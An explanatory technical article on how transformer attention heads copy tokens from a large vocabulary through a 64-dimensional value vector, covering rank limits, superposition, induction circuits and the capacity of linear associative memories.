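# How attention heads copy tokens from a vocabulary far larger than their dimension

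## What does a copying head do, and where is it narrow?

A copying head is a part of a transformer language model that makes the model more likely to write a token that has already appeared in the text. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predict the next token at each position. Names, program variables and other tokens often recur within a text, and a model that can use the earlier occurrence predicts the later one better. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another, and copying heads are the ones that specialise in passing on the token at an earlier position.

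Each head carries what it copies in a short vector. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 64 numbers. The model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a head that could copy any of them would have to distinguish between them all using only 64 numbers.

### From tokens to scores

A model's vocabulary is the set of V tokens it can read and write. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it on input and whose length is the model width, d_model. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which reproduces the model from random weights.

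The model keeps one running vector of this width at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer reads from it through a matrix multiplication and adds its output back. The feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output.

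To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of this final vector with each token's output vector, which is stored in the unembedding. The result is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns all V logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same vectors for input and output.

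The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term per head, so it is meaningful to ask how much a single head adds to a single token's logit. The formulas usually leave out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that normalization can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, except for a scaling factor that varies by position.

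### One token's path through a head

Each head has its own query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, and its own value and output matrices, which determine what it moves. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, each of these matrices connects the model's full width of 768 dimensions with a smaller space. The size of that space, called the head dimension or d_head, is the width divided by the 12 heads in each layer, or 768 / 12 = 64.

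Suppose the token " Ralph" (with its leading space) appears earlier in the text, and a first-layer copying head is operating at the current position.

1. The embedding matrix supplies the vector for " Ralph": 768 numbers.
2. The query matrix turns the residual stream at the current position into a query of 64 numbers. The key matrix turns the residual stream at every position up to this one into a key, also of 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of 64, gives each position one score, and a softmax over the positions turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
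3. The value matrix turns the 768 numbers at the position of " Ralph" into a value vector of 64.
4. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, which again gives 64 numbers. If nearly all the weight falls on " Ralph", the sum is nearly the value vector of " Ralph".
5. The output matrix expands the 64 numbers to 768, and the head adds them to the residual stream at the current position.
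6. The unembedding turns this addition into 50,257 changes of logit, one for each token. In a copying head, the change for " Ralph" is strongly positive.

A copying head reads a vector of length 768 from the residual stream, reduces it to a value vector of length 64, and writes a vector of length 768 back, which the unembedding turns into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues describe the value vector as a bottleneck, since it is much shorter than the residual stream and nothing else carries information from one position to another. A model can move more information between the same positions only by giving another head the same attention pattern, which they report models sometimes do.

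In one-layer transformers without feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads devote a large share of their capacity to copying. In one model, they classified 10 of 12 heads as copying heads based on the eigenvalues of the heads' weights. Attending to a token raised that token's own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Some heads copy only in a loose sense. For example, " Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph the name splits into "R" and "alph". Certain heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", a different token from the one they attended to. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense rather than a particular word.

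### The table from source token to output score

Once the attention weights are fixed, every step from embedding to logit is a matrix multiplication. Attending fully to a given token therefore always has the same direct effect on the logits, and one can write these effects into a table with a column for each source token and a row for each output token:

table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix (768 by 50,257), W_V the value matrix (64 by 768), W_O the output matrix (768 by 64) and W_U the unembedding (50,257 by 768). The product W_O W_V is the head's OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. The head's contribution to them comes from the 98,304 numbers in its value and output matrices. Ferrando and colleagues call the table the full OV circuit and write the product in the opposite order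 because they treat embeddings as rows instead of columns.

The table has far less freedom than its size suggests. Group the four matrices in pairs:

table = (W_U W_O) (W_V W_E)

The left-hand pair, W_U W_O, has 50,257 rows and 64 columns, and the right-hand pair has 64 rows and 50,257 columns. Each column of the table is thus a weighted sum of the 64 columns of W_U W_O, with the source token's value vector as the weights. The table's rank, which is the number of its columns that are independent, is therefore at most 64, or d_head in general. Training cannot set the effects of 65 source tokens independently, because some combination of those effects cancels out exactly, whatever the model's weights are.

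By comparison, a head that copied perfectly would raise the attended token's logit by 1 and leave every other logit alone. Its table would be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere, and rank 50,257. By a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the squared differences between a rank-64 matrix and the identity add up to at least 50,257 − 64 = 50,193. For a head with no effect, whose table is all zeros, the sum is 50,257. On this measure, the best possible rank-64 head reduces the error by about 0.13 percent.

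The same reasoning applies to where a head attends. The query and key matrices combine into the QK matrix, W_Q transposed times W_K, so the table of match scores between every pair of tokens also has rank at most d_head.

The table describes only the direct path. In later layers, the source position holds more than an embedding, and layers after the head can transform its output before it reaches the unembedding, but the value vector still has the same number of dimensions.

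### Dimensions in newer models

Vocabularies have grown much more than head dimensions since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with 201,088 tokens and 64 query heads per layer, each still of dimension 64. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a width of 4,096 and 32 heads for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B, which gives 128 dimensions per head. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) surveys official configuration files and lists Olmo 3 7B's vocabulary as 100,278. DeepSeek (2026) reports a vocabulary of 128K, a width of 7,168 and a head dimension of 512 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and describes a head dimension of 128 as a common choice elsewhere.

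| Model | Vocabulary (V) | Width (d_model) | Query heads per layer | Head dimension (d_head) | Tokens per head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 785 |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 64 | 64 | 3,142 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100,278 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 783 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 128,000 | 7,168 | 128 | 512 | about 250 |

The last column makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look better than it should, because most of the entries its heads attend to merge a block of several tokens into one vector, and all 128 heads use that same vector as both key and value. The gpt-oss models also share keys and values between heads, but to a lesser extent, with 64 query heads using 8 sets. Each set has 64 value numbers per position, so a gpt-oss layer has 8 × 64 = 512 per position. A layer of GPT-2 small has 768, although its residual stream is only about a quarter as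 wide.

The Qwen family's vocabulary grew from 151,936 tokens in a 2023 model to 248,320 in a 2026 model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000. The larger Gemma 4 models also reuse keys as values in the layers that attend over the whole text, so the same numbers are used both to find a token and to copy it.

### Two heads in sequence: the induction circuit

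A single copying head can only attend to tokens that seem plausible at the current position. A pair of heads in different layers can be more exact. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a pair, given the pattern A B … A, makes B more likely to come next. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is " cat" and B is " sat".

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to the A before it and writes information about A into the residual stream at B's position. That position then encodes both B, from its own embedding, and a trace of A. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the second A, where its query encodes A. Its key at each earlier position encodes the preceding token, so the key at B's position also encodes A and matches the query. The induction head therefore attends to B, reads B's identity through its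 value matrix and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues observed that when the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has no effect.

An identity has to pass through d_head numbers at four points in this circuit:

| Vector | Position | Identity it carries | What it must tell that identity apart from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the previous-token head | first A | A | tokens that precede other positions in the text |
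| Key of the induction head | B | A | tokens that precede other positions in the text |
| Query of the induction head | second A | A | tokens that precede other positions in the text |
| Value of the induction head | B | B | every other token in the vocabulary |

To find the right position, the match on A only has to score higher than matches at the other positions in the text, of which GPT-2 can hold 1,024, while the copy of B has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. But A's identity takes a longer route, through the previous-token head's value vector and then the induction head's key, and information can be lost at each step. The induction head's value matrix also has to filter out the trace of A at B's position, because any part that gets through adds something unwanted to the logits.

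Olsson and colleagues state that the rule applies regardless of what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues had tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. This is good evidence that the heads carry out a general procedure rather than look up stored word pairs. It is weaker evidence of how accurately they copy. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it attends to the right position on repeated random text and raises the likelihood of B, and a head can do both without making B the most likely next token. They add that real heads show these properties imperfectly and to varying degrees.

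### Four standards for a successful copy

The rule seems to hold for any token B, but the information about B has to pass through 64 numbers. Whether these conflict depends on what counts as a successful copy.

Tokens can share dimensions if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, which means representing more items than there are dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. This causes interference, the unwanted score that one item receives because its direction overlaps with another's. For example, suppose a head has d_head = 2 and a vocabulary of eight tokens, whose value vectors point 45 degrees apart around a circle. Each token's score is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the vector that arrives. When the head copies a token, that token scores 1, its two neighbours each score 0.71 because of interference, and the token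 opposite scores −1.

To reconstruct a token exactly, a head must pass on the token's identity and nothing else, so its table must be the identity matrix or a multiple of it. The toy head can't do this because its table has rank 2, while the identity matrix for eight tokens has rank 8. Real heads can't either, because their tables have rank at most d_head, which limits exact copying to d_head tokens. It is also impossible to recover the source position's whole residual stream from the value vector. In GPT-2 small, for example, the value matrix sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero.

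Top-1 retrieval requires only that the correct token score above every other token, so interference below the correct score does no harm. The toy head succeeds for all eight tokens, since the correct token scores 1 and the highest score for any other token is 0.71. The rank bound alone does not determine how many tokens can meet this condition. Elhage and colleagues mention a version of this standard as a possible test for copying, which measures how often a random token increases its own probability more than that of any other token.

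They also mention a looser version, in which the correct token need only be among the k tokens that gain most. Their reason is that a vocabulary contains near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter or without a leading space, and a head that favours one of these is hardly wrong. The looser standard also tolerates small disturbances. If the toy head's vector is turned by 30 degrees, the neighbour on that side is only 15 degrees away and gains most, but the correct token still comes second.

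The last standard is a high probability after the softmax, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. With the scores above, the toy head gives the correct token a probability of only 27 percent. Multiplying all its outputs by ten raises this to 90 percent without changing the ranking. A real vocabulary has many more incorrect tokens. If the correct token's logit exceeds all the others by the same margin m, its probability is 1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−m)), where V is the vocabulary size. To reach one half, the margin must equal the natural logarithm of V − 1, which is 10.8 for GPT-2 and 12.2 for gpt-oss. If all logits started equal and a perfect identity table raised the copied token's logit by just 1, that token's probability would be only about 0.005 percent in GPT-2. A single head does not have to produce the whole margin, since the logits are summed over all the model's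 components, and other components can raise the copied token's logit or lower those of other tokens.

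## How many tokens can be told apart in a few dimensions?

How many tokens a head can copy, judged by top-1 retrieval, depends mostly on geometry, so we can ignore the rest of the transformer for now. Each token has a code, a vector of d numbers (for a value vector, d is d_head). The head passes on one token's code, and every token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's own code. Codes have length 1 unless stated otherwise, so scores are cosines, as in the toy head. The overlap of two codes is the cosine of the angle between them.

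### Bits and right angles

Identifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits, and 64 numbers of 16 bits each provide 1,024. Even one 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, more than enough to give each token its own. But the model has to score tokens by dot products and can't look patterns up in a table. In one dimension, a dot product is just the product of two numbers, so only the tokens with the largest and smallest codes can ever get the highest score.

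A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular codes, but more codes fit if some overlaps can be negative. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied which arrangement of codes gives the largest worst-case gap between the correct class and its closest rival when a classifier has more classes than dimensions. They proved that up to 2d codes can keep a gap of 1, for instance by using both directions along every axis. A head with 64 dimensions could therefore separate 128 tokens as well as it separates 64 perpendicular ones, because the token at the opposite end of the axis scores −1 and so doesn't reduce the gap. With more than 2d codes, some pair must have a positive overlap.

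### All tokens on a circle

Top-1 retrieval works even when the overlaps between codes are positive. Two different codes of length 1 always have an overlap below 1, so the correct token always scores highest, however many tokens there are. Two dimensions are therefore enough for all 50,257 tokens, which can be spaced about 0.007 degrees apart on the circle that held eight in the toy head.

The trouble is the size of the win. If the codes have length r, the correct token scores r² and its two neighbours score r² cos(2π/V), so the gap is

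r²(1 − cos(2π/V)) ≈ 2π²r²/V² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ r²

for GPT-2's vocabulary. A better layout can't rescue the scheme, because Jiang and colleagues proved that even spacing gives the largest worst-case gap in two dimensions.

Computer arithmetic is too coarse for a gap this small. Just below 1, consecutive numbers in the standard 32-bit format are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about eight times the gap, so the correct token and its neighbours would round to the same score. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the spacing is 0.004, which is fine enough to separate only about 70 tokens on a circle. Making r larger doesn't help, because the spacing grows in proportion to the numbers. Noise also causes errors, since turning the arriving vector by 0.004 degrees is enough to give a neighbouring token the highest score.

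Rounding is not a problem for the softmax in principle, but the logits would have to be enormous. The correct token gets a probability of at least one half only if the exponentials of all the other logits add up to no more than its own. On the circle, this requires the logits of the nearest other tokens to be about 0.8 lower than the correct token's, which means r² must be about 100 million. Other components of a model contribute far smaller logits, so they could not correct or soften a prediction made with logits this large.

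A few more dimensions make the gap between the correct token's score and the others much larger. We can number the tokens, write each number with 16 binary digits, and use one dimension per digit, with +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. The correct token scores 16 and every other token scores at most 14, because each differing digit lowers the score by 2. The gap is an eighth of the correct score, which is large enough even for bfloat16. Sixteen dimensions are therefore ample for ranking, and no two of the 50,257 codes need to be perpendicular.

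### Random codes

Nothing in training favors binary numbering, but codes that point in random directions also work. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical overlap therefore has size 1/√d, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions.

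The closest rival is much closer than the typical one, because there are V − 1 chances for a large overlap. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the angles between many random vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, after suitable scaling, when the dimension grows along with the number of vectors. The chance that a Gaussian draw exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). About one draw in V goes past the point where V e^(−t²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln V), and

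largest overlap ≈ √(2 ln V / d).

For GPT-2's vocabulary and d = 64, this gives 0.58. The estimate is somewhat high because it leaves out a factor in the Gaussian tail and because overlaps on a sphere cannot exceed 1. Under the exact distribution, a typical token's largest overlap with any other token is about 0.5. Among all 1.26 billion pairs of tokens, the largest overlap would be about 0.66, so even in that case the wrong token would score about a third lower than the correct one.

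The formula also shows that a large vocabulary needs relatively few dimensions. If the largest tolerable overlap is fixed, ln V grows in proportion to d, so doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of tokens that can be told apart.

So far, equal lengths have guaranteed that the correct token scores highest. If lengths vary, a token with a long code can outscore one with a short code even when the short code arrives, so the ranking also depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each entry of each code is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1/d, so lengths vary around 1. When a code of length L arrives, the correct token scores L² and the highest-scoring other token scores about L√(2 ln V / d). With L = 1, the correct token scores highest if d exceeds 2 ln V, or about 22 for GPT-2. This threshold applies only to typical tokens. At d = 22, about 70 percent of tokens would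 score highest when their own codes arrive, and most of the rest would have short codes. At d = 64, the expected number of failures is about 0.04 among 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so most random draws of the whole vocabulary would contain none.

When token vectors differ in length, some tokens may also never score highest, whatever the input. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) gives an example with four classes in two dimensions, where one class's vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. For any input vector, one of the outer classes scores at least as high as the inner one. The paper concludes that most practitioners need not worry about such tokens, but it examined the output layers of whole models, and a single head has far fewer dimensions.

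### Limits on the packing

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, guarantees that a linear map can take any n points into a space with on the order of ln(n)/ε² dimensions while changing every distance by at most a fraction ε. Each token can be represented by a vector with V entries, with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are all perpendicular, and a map that nearly preserves their lengths and distances keeps them nearly perpendicular, so good packings exist in the smaller space.

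The lemma explains why the required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, but its constants are too loose to show whether a real head has enough dimensions. A common explicit version requires 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) dimensions to keep squared distances within a fraction ε. This guarantees top-1 retrieval if ε is below one third, which takes about 1,000 dimensions for GPT-2's vocabulary. With 64 dimensions this version guarantees nothing, so the direct calculation for random codes is the better guide.

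The logarithm is close to unavoidable. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that some sets of n points require on the order of ln(n)/ε² dimensions even if the map is nonlinear. For the perpendicular vectors that represent tokens, Noga Alon proved a slightly weaker lower bound, which *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) gives as ln(n)/ε² divided by ln(1/ε). *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026) improves the upper bound, but the large saving it describes occurs where ε² is about ln(n)/n. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is an ε of about 0.015, far stricter than a copying head needs.

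The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how small the largest overlap can be:

largest overlap ≥ √((V − d) / (d(V − 1))).

With V = 50,257 and d = 64, the right-hand side is 0.125, almost exactly 1/√d. The bound holds because the table of scores has rank at most d. In any such matrix, the sum of the squared entries is at least (diagonal sum)²/d. The table has ones on its diagonal, so its diagonal sum is V and its squared entries add up to at least V²/d. Subtracting the V ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives the expression under the root.

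This argument also holds when a token has different codes for writing and scoring, as it can in an attention head. The head writes with its value vectors, and the model scores with the unembedding vectors mapped through the head's output matrix. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states Alon's version of the bound for symmetric tables, but the calculation with squared entries doesn't require symmetry. Separate codes therefore can't get below 0.125 either, provided that every token's score with itself is 1.

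No arrangement of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens reaches the Welch bound in 64 dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that all overlaps have the same size in an arrangement that reaches the bound, and that such arrangements exist only for up to d(d + 1)/2 vectors, which is 2,080 when d = 64. This limit rules out such an arrangement of GPT-2's vocabulary in fewer than 317 dimensions.

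| Largest positive overlap for 50,257 codes in 64 dimensions | Value |
|---|---|
| Random codes, worst of all pairs | about 0.66 |
| Random codes, closest rival of a typical token | about 0.5 |
| Codes chosen one at a time, skipping any too close to an earlier one | at most about 0.49 for every pair |

The last row of the table comes from a volume argument. Each chosen code rules out a small cap of the sphere around it, and as long as the caps cover less than the whole sphere, there is room for another code. Careful selection can therefore reduce the worst overlap from 0.66 to 0.49, but it can barely lower the mean squared overlap. The rank argument shows that this mean is at least 0.0156 for any arrangement, and for random codes it is already 1/64, only about 0.1 percent above the bound.

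Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, generalized the one-token case by asking how many dimensions are needed if up to k of V items can be present at once and a dot product must recover each item's strength to within a fixed error. This standard is stricter than top-1 retrieval, since every absent token must score close to zero and not just below the winner. On the order of k² ln V dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. With k = 1, the number again grows with the logarithm of V. They also found that each item's writing vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other items' scoring vectors, but the writing vectors can overlap heavily with one another, as can the scoring vectors. Finding that two tokens have similar value vectors in some head is therefore not enough to show that the head confuses them.

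None of these bounds determines which tokens end up as neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional final layer on automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks. In all five runs, training placed cat and dog next to each other. When they fixed the codes in advance with cat and dog opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95 percent, compared with 91.90 and 92.13 percent for the other two arrangements. The difference is small, but it suggests that when some classes must be close together, training puts similar ones there. For the same reason, token codes in a trained head are probably not random, and the closest pairs should overlap more than the random estimate predicts.

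### From first place to a high probability

To find how large the logits must be, multiply all scores by a factor s, so that the correct token has logit s and each rival has s times its overlap. If the overlaps behave like Gaussian draws with variance 1/d, then e raised to a rival's logit averages e^(s²/2d). The correct token has probability one half when its own exponential equals the total of its rivals:

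e^s = (V − 1) e^(s²/2d), or s − s²/(2d) = ln(V − 1).

For GPT-2's vocabulary and d = 64, the solution is s ≈ 11.9. If every rival had a logit of zero, s would be 10.8, the margin worked out earlier for equal rivals. Fitting the whole vocabulary into 64 dimensions therefore raises s by only about 1.1 logits. With the 201,088 tokens of the gpt-oss models and the same head dimension, s rises to 13.7.

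As d shrinks, the requirement grows slowly at first and then very fast. The second column below uses the Gaussian approximation, and the third uses the exact average for random codes of length 1.

| Dimensions (d) | Correct logit needed, Gaussian approximation | Correct logit needed, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 64 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
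| 22 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| 16 | no solution | 18.7 |
| 8 | no solution | 50 |
| 4 | no solution | 1,170 |

The Gaussian equation has no solution below d = 2 ln V, because s − s²/(2d) never rises above d/2. This is the same threshold of about 22 dimensions, but it does not limit codes of equal length. The approximation allows overlaps greater than 1, which are impossible, and in few dimensions these overlaps dominate the total. The exact figures stay finite down to the circle, where the figure is 100 million. In the lowest rows, they are averages over very uneven cases, since a few close neighbours make up most of the competition and some tokens have closer neighbours than others.

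At 64 dimensions, if the arriving vector and the scoring code have equal lengths, a logit of 12 needs lengths of only about 3.5, compared with 10,000 on the circle. Liu and colleagues made a similar calculation for a model's final layer, with the final vector pointing exactly along one token's direction. They found that the width-dependent part of the prediction error comes from the squared overlaps, which corresponds to the s²/2d term here. They also explain why models don't make all their vectors longer. Many texts have several plausible next tokens, and if the vectors are too long, every state of the model puts nearly all its probability on one of them.

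Some evidence from trained networks suggests that the worst-case gap matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with final layers of different dimensions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the dimension shrank, accuracy fell slowly, closely following the curve of the best achievable gap. However, image classes are not tokens, and the networks could learn features suited to their final layers. A copying head has less freedom because all its codes must come from applying the same value matrix to the embeddings. This restriction becomes important when a head has to store arbitrary pairs of tokens.

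### Why tokens suit superposition

Near-perpendicular codes are an example of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration that neural networks learn superposition by themselves. It trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature is a number that is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to compress it, multiplies the result by the transpose of W to expand it, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called a ReLU). Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

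With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU did not represent more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

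Elhage and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting the expected error according to how many features are active at once. When features are rare, the cases with at most one active feature dominate, and there the ReLU removes all negative interference while a slightly negative constant removes small positive interference. When several features are active together, their interference can add up, and the ReLU can no longer separate it from a real signal.

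Tokens are the most favourable case, because each position in the text contains exactly one. Low frequency alone would not guarantee this. If 50,257 features were each active independently with probability 1/50,257, two or more would be active at once about 26 percent of the time. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish between alternating interference, where one of two features is present and the model must not mistake it for the other, and simultaneous interference, where both are present and their signals mix. They argue that alternating interference is fairly easy to handle, because the model only has to separate high values from low ones, and that simultaneous interference is what usually discourages superposition. Features that never occur together avoid simultaneous interference. Their example is short sequences of words, but the argument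 applies equally to single tokens. They also predict, but did not measure, that keys, queries and values hold more features than dimensions.

The comparison with the toy networks holds even though a head's direct path to the logits is linear and the linear toy network never learned superposition. That network had to reproduce its input with a small squared error, which is close to requiring exact reconstruction. A language model is instead trained on the probabilities after the softmax. The softmax acts like the ReLU, turning many small positive scores into negligible probabilities as long as the correct logit is far enough ahead.

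Sparsity remains the usual control in work on these toy networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports the same shift towards nearly perpendicular arrangements as sparsity increases, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still varies superposition by setting how often features are active. Liu and colleagues showed that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also affects superposition when the data is fixed. Weak or negative weight decay led a network to represent all its features with overlaps, while strong decay led it to keep only about as many features as it had dimensions. With strong superposition, around d²/2 features had long, well-separated vectors, far more than d.

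The 2022 paper warned that it was very unclear how far its results would carry over to real networks. Liu and colleagues have since provided a partial answer for output vectors, which models use to score tokens. They measured the overlaps between these vectors in four families of language models, including GPT-2, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to one over the model's width, as it would be for well-spread codes. This shows that the vocabulary is well spread across the residual stream, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It does not show that the vocabulary stays well spread after a head has reduced each token's vector to 64 numbers.

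## How many token pairs can a head's weights store?

Random codes of 64 numbers can distinguish GPT-2's 50,257 tokens if the code arriving from the source position matches the code that scores the token. In a real head, the first code comes from the token's embedding and the second from its unembedding, and many models learn these separately. If the two are unrelated, the direction that raises the logit of " Ralph" on output can't be predicted from the direction that represents " Ralph" on input. The head's OV matrix then has to map one to the other separately for every token, which is as hard as memorising 50,257 arbitrary pairs.

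### The OV matrix as an associative memory

A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores such a list. Write e_x for the input vector of token x, u_y for the output vector of token y, d for the length of both, and W for the matrix. When token x arrives, token y scores

u_y · (W e_x).

The matrix W stores the pair (x, y) if y scores above every other token when the input is x, which is the top-1 standard. In a copying head, W is the OV matrix, d is the model width, and each token is paired with itself. The rank of W is at most d_head.

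Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used this view to study how induction heads form. They trained small two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of characters. Each sequence had a few trigger characters, and each trigger's successor stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, so predicting it required an induction head. In the main experiments, they froze the embeddings, the unembeddings and the induction head's value matrix at random values, so the output matrix had to learn the translation. It learned the right pairs even when they trained it alone, with attention still spread almost evenly over the text. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned these pairs.

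These experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters and usually 128 dimensions, and the head was as wide as the model. Sixty-five random vectors in 128 dimensions interfere very little. The result is good evidence that training builds memories of this kind, but the experiments did not test how many pairs such memories can hold.

### One term per pair

The simplest way to build W is to add one term for each token:

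W = sum over all tokens z of u_z e_zᵀ.

This is called the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns a vector v into u_z multiplied by the overlap e_z · v. Gradient descent builds the same kind of matrix. Bietti and colleagues showed that when the embeddings are fixed, every training step adds a weighted sum of these outer products.

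Suppose there are N pairs and all the vectors are random, with length 1. When e_x arrives, the matrix returns

W e_x = u_x + sum over z ≠ x of (e_z · e_x) u_z.

The first term is the correct output vector. The others are there because e_x overlaps slightly with every other input vector, so each stored pair leaks a little of its own output. The correct token's score is therefore

1 + sum over z ≠ x of (u_x · u_z)(e_z · e_x).

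Both overlaps have a typical size of 1/√d, so each product has a typical size of 1/d, with a random sign. Adding about N of these products gives noise with a typical size of √N/d. A wrong token's score has nearly the same noise but lacks the 1. It has two extra terms of size 1/√d, which matter little when N is much larger than d.

For GPT-2's vocabulary and width, the noise has a standard deviation of √50,257 / 768 = 0.29. That is well below 1, but the correct token must outscore 50,256 wrong ones, and the largest of that many Gaussian draws is typically about 4.2 standard deviations. The highest-scoring wrong token therefore scores about 1.2, and the correct token would score highest only about one time in five. The Hebbian rule would fail for GPT-2's vocabulary even if a head could use all 768 dimensions.

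A head in GPT-2 small can use only 64 of the 768 directions of its input. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) constructs a matrix of rank m by multiplying the Hebbian matrix by a random matrix that keeps only m directions of the input. The overlaps between inputs then have a typical size of 1/√m instead of 1/√d, and the noise grows to √(N/(md)). For one head of GPT-2 small, md = 64 × 768 = 49,152, which is slightly less than the vocabulary size, and the noise is about 1.01. A typical wrong token's score is then about as large as the correct token's advantage, and thousands of wrong tokens score higher than the correct one.

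Nichani and colleagues proved that this construction stores all N pairs with high probability if md exceeds N times some power of ln N. At full rank, md becomes d², and the proof requires roughly the fourth power of ln N, which is about 13,700 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The theorem therefore shows that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but it gives no usable figure for a real head.

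They also tested the full-rank case on copying by training d × d matrices to map every token to itself, f(x) = x. They recorded the largest N for which a matrix reached 99 percent accuracy. The required d² grew in proportion to N ln N, so with unrelated input and output vectors, the identity function needed as many weights as the theory predicts for any other list of pairs.

The vectors stayed random throughout. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that a whole network shares its embeddings, so a single memory cannot adapt them to its own task. They also note that if the vectors did not overlap, a d × d matrix could store only d pairs.

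### The exact threshold at full rank

In May 2026, two groups independently identified the exact constant for matrices of full rank. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, conjectured it and then proved it in an August revision. For random Gaussian vectors, as d and N both grow, some matrix stores all N pairs if d² exceeds 2N ln N by any fixed percentage, and no matrix does if d² is below 2N ln N by any fixed percentage. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold by a different route. They express it as a critical value of 1/2 for the load N ln N / d².

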